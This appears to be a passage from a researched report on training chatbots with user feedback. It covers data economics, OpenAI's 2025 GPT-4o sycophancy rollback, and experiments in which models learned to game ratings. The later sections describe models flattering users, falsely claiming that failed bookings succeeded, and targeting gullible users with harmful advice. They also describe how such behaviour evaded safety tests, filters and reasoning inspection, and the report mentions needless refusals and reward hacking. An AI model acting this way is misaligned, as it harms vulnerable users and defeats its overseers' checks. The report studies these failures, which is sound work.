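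Shopify uses failed conversations to train its models. *Model Optimization Flywheel*, a talk by McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, describes the process. Shopify first calibrates an automated judge against human labels. It uses the judge to improve a large model's prompt, then trains smaller models to imitate the large one, using both live traffic and simulated merchants. After release, software picks out conversations with low scores, a stronger model critiques and repairs them, and Shopify trains on the repaired versions.

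The talk's abstract reports that the loop lowered costs and waiting times and improved quality, but it gives no figures. The process also changes prompts and weights together, so an overall gain would not show what the users' conversations contributed. A fair test would compare the retrained model with the old model equipped with the best available prompt and search. Companies also have a practical reason to try those improvements first, since they can revise a prompt in hours and undo the change instantly, while training takes days (*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, 2026).

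### User logs compared with other training data

A company with few users can pay people to label replies or have a model generate the data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared these options at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). They estimated that a human comparison of two replies costs about $1.30, while a synthetic one, in which models write the replies and judge them, costs 1 to 2 cents. For general requests, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

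The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, though most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars spent. With $13,000, enough for 10,000 human comparisons, human data beat the best synthetic result on general requests for two of the three models, but never on summaries. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on 230 human examples, and 53% after 12,000.

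The synthetic data still depended on earlier human work, because the models that produced it had learned from people. A language model also judged the results, and it may have shared the preferences of the model that labelled the synthetic data. In a small check, however, its judgments matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters' judgments matched each other.

Banerjee and colleagues did not test chatbot logs, which a company gets without paying for each example. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, separated the value of users' requests from that of the replies. They kept the user prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and had more than 50 open models write new replies. They then trained copies of the same 8-billion-weight Llama model on 250,000 conversations each, using a different model's replies for each copy. The copies' AlpacaEval scores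 ranged from 13 to 41, depending on which model had written the replies. Adding more conversations soon brought little benefit with ChatGPT's original replies, but with three other models' replies, performance kept rising up to 500,000 conversations. Old requests can therefore stay useful after the logged replies become outdated.

Users' reactions can also replace some paid comparisons. *WildReward* trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, which another model had labelled according to how users reacted. On one standard test, the reward model chose the better reply 86% of the time, while the best model trained on conventional comparisons reached 95%. On a test of whether a model ignores length and style, it scored 70%, while the others scored at most 63%. It was built on a newer language model than the others, which may explain part of that lead.

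The same experiment shows how much a few bad labels can matter. Users had complained about 572 justified refusals, roughly 0.3% of the data. After the researchers corrected those labels, a smaller version of the reward model recognised a justified refusal 90% of the time, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, fell from 97% to 72%.

Logs should also cover more kinds of requests than paid data, but they do so reliably only when carefully selected. Jin and colleagues found that WildChat requests varied more than those in two widely used collections of paid feedback, though only slightly more than in one. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that randomly chosen WildChat users were not necessarily more varied than invented users, partly because many of the WildChat users discussed only coding. A selected group of 5,000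 users was much more varied than any of the collections of invented users.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Rare needs | Reliability of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User logs | Cheap to collect, but filtering and labelling cost money | Real requests | Present, but hard to find | Low without filtering |
| Paid raters and experts | About $1.30 per comparison; more for specialists | Depends on the task | The company can hire specialists | Better, but raters often disagree |
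| Synthetic data | 1 to 2 cents per comparison | Depends on the model that writes it | Only those the designers or the model think of | Consistent, but can repeat the judge's biases |
| Simulated tasks | Building the tasks and running the model | Good for tasks with clear rules | Only those the designers think of | High when a test can check the result |

Artificial data can train a better model than real user data, even in online shopping, where companies have long trained on user logs. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) trained four recommendation models on artificial shopping histories. All four predicted real shoppers' choices better than the same models trained on real histories. The test included only products that appeared in both data sets, so it did not measure how the models handled other products.

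### Whether more users bring a lasting lead

If user data improves a product, the company with the most users might pull further ahead each year. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that such feedback loops raise barriers to entry, using Google's search monopoly as a case study. In this account, a company's power comes less from the data it already has than from control over how new data is generated and who can use it.

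The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright worked out when such a lead lasts. In the model of Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, a product is worth

*s* + *f*(*N*)

to each customer. Here *s* is its value without customer data, *N* is the number of customers the company has learned from, and *f* is the value of what it learned, which rises with *N* up to a limit. Two companies compete on price in every period, and each takes into account that winning customers now will improve its product later.

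A newcomer with less data can win in this model. Suppose an established chatbot is worth $10 a month to each customer and no longer improves with more data. A new one is worth $8, but would be worth $13 after a month of learning from those customers. If both cost the same to run and the established company sells at cost, the newcomer has to charge $2 less than cost for the first month. After that, it can charge up to $3 more than cost and keep the customers. The newcomer needs a better way of learning from data and enough money to cover the early loss.

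Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Is knowledge power?* that a company's advantage from user data lasts only if the data adds a lot of value, stays relevant, and is hard to replace, and if rivals cannot easily copy the improvements. Smart thermostats, for example, learn a household's preferences quickly, so a new brand soon catches up. By contrast, raising a self-driving car's accuracy from 99% to 99.99% takes far more driving data than earlier improvements, but may determine whether the car is safe enough to sell.

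The value of additional chatbot data probably depends on the task. A company soon has more ordinary requests, such as questions about recipes, than it can use, but more examples of rare failures in long coding tasks may keep improving the product. Chat data also ages quickly. Meta found that its reward model became much less accurate within a month. Ageing makes an old archive less valuable and favours companies with heavy traffic, which can replace their data sooner.

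Rivals can also train their own models on a chatbot's replies. The WildChat experiments show that this can work well, but the new models don't pick up all of the chatbot's strengths. Feuer and Hegde compared two large models with the small models trained on their replies. On six benchmarks, the small model trained on the stronger model's replies beat the other small model only half the time, no better than chance.

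Developers also have substitutes for user data. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that they can buy training data or get it from open sources. That argument is more convincing for the text used in pretraining than for recent conversations with a rival's chatbot, which are rarely for sale. But a newcomer can start from an open model, as Cursor did when it built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

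Recent competition provides little evidence that having the most users guarantees the best model. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main rivals while it still trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. It later began training on chats by default, which suggests that it expected the extra data to be worth having. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, describe competition between the developers of large models as strong and dynamic, but warn that a handful of companies could still freeze the market. A company can also keep a large market share for reasons other than model quality, such as a familiar brand or preinstallation on new phones.

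Memory features could make a data lead more durable because they give existing users a reason not to switch. Training on everyone's conversations improves the product for new customers too, and Hagiu and Wright find that a company is hardest to displace when it does both. People who expect to use one chatbot for years have a reason to pick the one they think others will use, because it will improve the most.

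### Who gets the gains

Some of the reported gains go mainly to the company. NVIDIA's smaller router lowers its computing costs, while employees wait only a fraction of a second less. Nie and colleagues at Meta measured success by engagement, which rose with seven of the eight versions released to the public. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. Part of the improvement came from image generation, a new feature, rather than from user data. More engagement is good for Meta but may or may not be good for someone who stays up late talking to a character.

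The second measure also favours frequent users, because it averages total activity. If activity is measured in messages, one person who sends 30 more a week raises the average as much as 30 people who each send one more. A company that chooses versions this way can please its most active users without improving the product for most people.

Other changes at Meta helped users more directly. Needless refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions. Meta also saw in its logs that characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. It built training data from these failures and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's preference for English. On a set of difficult examples, the error rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

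Users can also gain through lower prices. In Hagiu and Wright's model, companies charge less to attract customers whose data will be valuable later. OpenAI, for example, gives free API use to organisations that share their traffic. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright warn that forcing leading companies to share data with rivals could therefore backfire, because a company that expects to share its data has less reason to offer customers a good price.

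## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the update within days because it made the chatbot flatter users too heavily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a short report on the rollback and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Together, the reports explain in unusual detail how users' ratings can help make a chatbot worse.

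### How OpenAI prepared the update

OpenAI's engineers develop many small changes to training, test each one separately and then combine them in a single new version. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards the model based on several signals and decides how much weight each one gets. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it.

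The April update was meant to improve, among other things, the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of the data. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.

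OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before releasing a model. Offline evaluations measured its performance on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked with the model to judge how it felt to use, which they called a "vibe check". Safety tests covered dangerous replies and could block a launch. OpenAI then compared versions in a small A/B test, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage.

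One version, called HH inside the company, did best in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised them as geniuses. One of them tested it with a joke plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later described more serious effects, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse.

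By Sunday OpenAI realized that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. Changing the prompt requires no training, but OpenAI has since written that it affects a model's replies less than training does. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version, which it did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that all free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday afternoon, and that Altman hoped paying users would get it later that day.

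The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI described its replies as "more balanced", but they were so only in comparison with HH's. Altman admitted on X that recent updates, including GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

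Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Most of the cases probably involved versions other than the April update, since it was in general use for only about five days and Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Case reports also cannot show how many of these crises would have happened anyway.

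### OpenAI's explanation

In its first report, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its explanation in the second report was more specific but more cautious. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not describe the primary reward.

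Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, but neither includes the most informative experiment, which would be to retrain the same version without the thumbs reward and measure the difference.

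A toy example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a user asks about the soggy cereal cafe, and the model in training writes two replies. The candid one points out that few people would pay for cereal that has gone soft, and the flattering one praises the idea. The main reward scores the candid reply 0.3 higher, while the reward from user ratings scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If user ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight and the main reward carries the rest, the candid reply leads by

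0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.5*w* = 0.3 − 0.8*w*.

The lead reaches zero when *w* is 0.375, so the flattering reply wins once ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight.

| Weight on user ratings | Lead of the candid reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.30 | Candid |
| 20% | +0.14 | Candid |
| 35% | +0.02 | Candid |
| 40% | −0.02 | Flattering |
| 50% | −0.10 | Flattering |

Between 35% and 40%, the difference in reward is tiny, but over many training steps it can decide most of the model's answers.

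The example also shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. With 30% of the weight on ratings, the candid reply still leads by 0.06. Suppose another change, such as newer data, cuts the candid reply's lead on the main reward from 0.3 to 0.2. On its own, this change leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.2. With both changes, the candid reply falls behind by 0.01 (0.2 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.01), and the model learns to flatter.

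The threshold also depends on the question. For a sum with one right answer, the main reward might favour the correct reply by 0.9, so ratings would need more than 64% of the weight to reverse the choice. If real rewards work similarly, flattery should appear first in replies about business ideas and personal decisions, and maths and coding tests would give little warning of it. Meta's experiment with Love reactions, described earlier, measured a trade-off of this kind between users' approval and helpfulness.

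### Why the checks missed it

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, and staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not included their work in the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

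The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They could miss a reply that praises a man's generosity when he asks whether to lend his savings to someone he met last week, because he is not malicious and the praise is not dangerous in itself. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

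The A/B test had a different weakness, which was that OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it. A good result could show that the training had worked as intended, but not that users' approval was a good target. Return visits are a separate measure, but people may also return more often to a chatbot that flatters them.

An average across users also hides severe effects on a few of them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 100,000 people, that would be about 70, too few to change the average rating much even if the new version harmed all of them. Users may also enjoy praise at first but tire of it after several days, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

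The A/B test may have been right about what most users liked despite the public complaints, since people who post about a chatbot on X are not a random sample of its users. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it decided that a version many users preferred was still bad for them.

The staff who tested the model by hand came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI wrote that some of them felt the model was "slightly off", but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member said the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. That discussion may never have become part of the formal test results. OpenAI knew that its own experts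 had doubts but released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The two reports contain more than a dozen promises, some of them vague. The table lists the main promises that later publications help assess, and two whose outcomes are less clear.

| Promise | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Train models against sycophancy | OpenAI did this for GPT-5 |
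| Make sycophancy tests part of the release process | OpenAI published results for GPT-5; its 2026 reports put more emphasis on related risks |
| Block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good | OpenAI released a model in August 2026 despite a worse result on one offline test |
| Let users choose among personalities | Available by late 2025 |
| Explain the known limitations of smaller updates | OpenAI published safety reports on new default models in May and August 2026 |
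| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear |
| Let volunteers try some models before release | Unclear |

The best evidence of progress is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model that August. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real traffic and used the scores as a reward in training. It then tested the models on fixed messages that might provoke a sycophantic reply. On this test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o.

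These are large improvements, though OpenAI called the A/B figures preliminary and gave no starting rate. A 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used the same automated grader for training and testing. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader classified as flattery.

OpenAI continued to learn from user preferences in other parts of the product. It trained GPT-5's router, which chose the model that answered each question, partly on which replies users preferred and when they switched models. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of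 the year.

OpenAI's 2026 reports are less informative about flattery. The safety and health sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) contain tests of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, but no separate sycophancy score. The safety, health and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report improvements on those three tests and less deception than in an earlier model, but also include no sycophancy score. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a chatbot can praise a user's terrible business plan without encouraging emotional reliance. OpenAI may still test for flattery internally, but these sections don't allow a comparison with GPT-5.

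For its GPT-6 tests, OpenAI also collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors and checked whether the new model repeated those errors. An automated grader can look up the facts, so a mistaken complaint should do less damage in these tests than it would as a training reward.

In August 2026, as in April 2025, OpenAI released a model with good online test results despite a warning sign. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on an offline self-harm test with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during online testing. In 2025 it had promised to block launches over such warnings even when A/B results looked good. The online evidence was better this time because it concerned harmful replies rather than users' enjoyment, but OpenAI had not yet explained why the two tests gave different results and said it would investigate after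 the launch.

### Outside tests in 2026

Outside researchers have found no general decline in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Astra. They sent each model 60 messages about 30 decisions, such as how to invest money. The user leaned one way in half of the messages and the other way in the rest. Every model gave more arguments for the user's preferred side than against it. Sycophancy showed no significant trend across models released since 2024.

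This definition of sycophancy is broad, since a user may be leaning towards the better option. The results also combine many companies, so they don't contradict the improvement OpenAI measured between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Progress at a single company can be uneven too. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

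Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 people, some of whom used a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. Those participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, in which users preferred HH. One explanation is that people like some validation but not too much. The experimental chatbot was more sycophantic than all 102 models on the market, whereas HH may have been closer to the level most users enjoy.

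### A mistake in the weights or a lasting problem

OpenAI may have set some weights badly in the April update and since corrected them. Alternatively, training on approval may always push a model towards flattery, in which case the problem will return. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix, and that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

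GPT-5 is good evidence that sycophancy is avoidable in modern training, since OpenAI reduced it considerably after measuring and penalising it. Differences between models also support this. For *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta tested 14 models on messages that invited unjustified agreement. The share of replies that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models.

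People choosing between replies do not always favor flattery. In three collections of such choices, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in a collection built to represent diverse values, with annotators from five countries. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings probably resemble the Chatbot Arena votes more closely, because both come from users judging replies in their own conversations.

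But a weighting error does not explain why GG was already sycophantic. According to OpenAI's second report, the thumbs reward was new in the April update, so GG became sycophantic without it. However, the first report describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so earlier versions may have learned from ratings in some other way.

User ratings are unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five families of models through training. Even the base models changed their answers to fit a claim in the prompt. They rarely gave up a correct answer when the user objected, but this behavior appeared in every model after further training, which included imitating example replies as well as training on preferences.

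Replacing users with an automated judge does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges told to reward qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judges rewarded the opposite qualities. The 3-point gap was small, and the team had picked qualities likely to produce one, but it had grown throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps.

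Memory may be a larger problem than OpenAI's report suggested. When the Meta team put a short user profile directly before the question, wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of seven points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It may be smaller in everyday use, because the profiles were synthetic and the effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. A model could still pass a sycophancy test with an empty memory and then flatter regular users after release.

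The weighting error is a plausible explanation for why HH was worse than GG, and OpenAI could correct it. The pressure towards flattery is more persistent, because a company can also reward approval when it chooses which version to release. Even if OpenAI had removed thumbs ratings from training, it would still have been choosing among several versions of GPT-4o partly by which one users liked and came back to. Choosing one of a handful of candidates exerts much weaker pressure than thousands of training steps. But if the company repeats that choice with every update, and builds each new version on the one it chose before, small shifts towards flattery can add up.

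## How models learn to exploit the users who rate them

A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by solving a user's problem or by convincing the user that the problem is solved, and training on ratings rewards both equally. Researchers call it feedback gaming when a model raises its ratings by influencing the people who give them, at their expense. The flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update was a mild example. Composer's needless questions were a different kind of reward hacking, because they exploited a flaw in the reward formula without changing anyone's opinion.

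If a few replies out of thousands happen to mislead users and get high ratings, training makes similar replies more common, so a model can learn to game feedback without planning to.

### Three weaknesses in users' ratings

Many people like being agreed with. Someone who is trying to quit smoking may prefer a chatbot that approves of one last cigarette to one that advises against it.

Users also tend to rate a reply before they know how its advice turns out. A couple planning a walk may give a suggested route a thumbs-up in the evening and discover the next morning that a landslide has closed the path.

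Finally, users often can't see what the system did. If an agent tries to reserve a table and the restaurant's website returns an error, the agent can still report that the table is booked, and the user can't tell from the message that this is false.

Each weakness needs a different remedy. Waiting before asking for a rating would help the walkers, and showing the error would help the diners, but neither would make the smoker prefer unwelcome advice.

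### An experiment with four simulated products

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to exploit all three. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, in repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users.

In each round, the current version of the model talked with the simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The training program treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on them with KTO, the method for single ratings described earlier. The new version then held the next round of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 different openings,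 so none repeated within a run.

| Setting | What the user does | What tends to raise the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a temptation, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Asks for a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
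| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to do something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
| Politics | Asks a leading question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all cases, though it gave some poor advice on actions and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, one example shows the model telling a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't make a huge difference. In another, it congratulated a couple on a restaurant reservation it had failed to make.

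The researchers evaluated the checkpoint with the highest ratings, which is the one a company relying on those ratings would release. They got similar results in early tests of a simpler method, which trained the model only to imitate the best-rated conversations.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement. This was unrealistic because many people would rate honest advice higher, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were exploitable. The model could read notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might save. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

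The model learned to behave harmfully with the exploitable users and normally with almost everyone else. The researchers showed this with two versions of a user called Mateo, who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. Both versions sent the same message asking for help with his anger. When Mateo was described in the notes as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When he was described as gullible, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to assert his dominance.

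The model could also identify exploitable users from notes that didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target those who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious at first.

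In another variant, conversations with exploitable users and other users began identically, so the model had to tell the two groups apart by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users. Because it sometimes misjudged who was exploitable, it also behaved harmfully in 20% of conversations with the others, who would not have rewarded the behavior.

### Why targeting hides the harm

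Suppose a company checks 50 random conversations before a release, and the new version behaves harmfully in 2% of all conversations. The chance that a given conversation is harmless is 0.98, so the chance that all 50 are harmless is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

The check therefore misses the problem 36% of the time, even if reviewers recognise every harmful reply they read. The share of harmful conversations may be much lower than the share of exploitable users, because vulnerable people also ask about everyday things such as recipes and train times.

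| Share of conversations affected | Chance that a sample of 50 contains none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Reviewers who find one bad reply could mistake it for a random error. To see the pattern, they would need several bad replies and the notes about each user. An A/B test would favor the harmful version, because users rate it higher.

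Standard safety tests also did not detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, which measure how much a model's quiz answers and its comments on a text change with the user's stated opinion. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
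| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, and the one that lied about bookings scored the same. The tests don't include notes about a gullible user, so they never trigger the targeted behaviour. In an online summary of the work, the researchers suggested that adding such notes would probably raise the scores, but had not yet tried it.

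Inspecting the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard. When the team asked a trained model to write out its reasons before replying, the model nearly always argued that its harmful advice was for the user's own good. In one test, the model wrote that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine, but still recommended the drug, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

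### Added safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This had little effect on therapy talk, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the test scores, as the table shows, so a company that relied on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but none of the versions they tried worked reliably. In therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, yet the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the model extrapolating from milder cases. If sympathy for a craving consistently gets higher ratings than a plain warning, training pushes the model towards more sympathy, and eventually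 towards approval. The filter eventually removed nearly all of the model's therapy conversations. A company could monitor the share of conversations its filter rejects, since a rise suggests that the model is getting worse even if the remaining training data looks clean.

The filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking. For example, after failing to buy a film festival pass, it suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring and that the user should try a shorter film first. The filter often let such replies through, even though its input included the error message and its instructions explicitly described hiding errors as deception.

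### How far the results apply

The experiment shows that feedback gaming can happen, but not how often it would in a real product. The booking tool failed every time, which a company would notice and fix. In the advice setting, risky actions always led to a good experience. The simulated users also rated every conversation, while real users rate very few.

The simulated rating was also the only reward for these conversations, whereas companies such as Meta and OpenAI combine user approval with rewards for safety or accuracy, which can outweigh it. The added safety examples didn't properly test this combination, because they came from other conversations. Using the rejected conversations as negative examples came closer and helped in some settings, but not consistently.

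The models were small by current standards. The team found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, so the effect isn't specific to Llama. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

In response to doubts about how realistic their simulated users are, Williams and colleagues say that only a small minority of real users has to behave like them. Their online summary argues that the number of exploitable users probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if little of its training text is about Paris. For example, if a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, users rate 0.6% of them, and 2% of the ratings come from exploitable users, the company collects 1,200 ratings a day from exploitable users.

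This is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible, but it doesn't show that real users reward harmful replies, or that their ratings would outweigh a company's other rewards.

### Studies of real users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people reward replies that mislead them. In one of its three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others got one that didn't flatter them.

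After eight rounds of conversation, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Using a warmer or more neutral style did not significantly change these effects, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human.

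Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, according to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues that covers two of the experiments. Training can amplify even a small advantage like this if it is consistent. The effects also held across personality types and attitudes to AI, so the weakness isn't limited to unusually gullible people.

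Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, disliked flattery, but they used the unusually sycophantic chatbot described earlier. Neither team trained a model on its participants' ratings, so both teams tested only the first half of the process that Williams and colleagues simulated.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Automated tools flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a random check of 50 conversations would find none at least 95% of the time. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

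In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This matches the simulations' assumptions about some users. But it doesn't show that training on ratings caused Claude's behaviour, since the users often asked for validation or for decisions. The flagged share of rated conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

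Williams and colleagues point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companion apps that were publicly known to train on user feedback. That is a reason to investigate those apps, but too few companies disclose their training methods to allow a fair comparison with other apps.

### Later ratings

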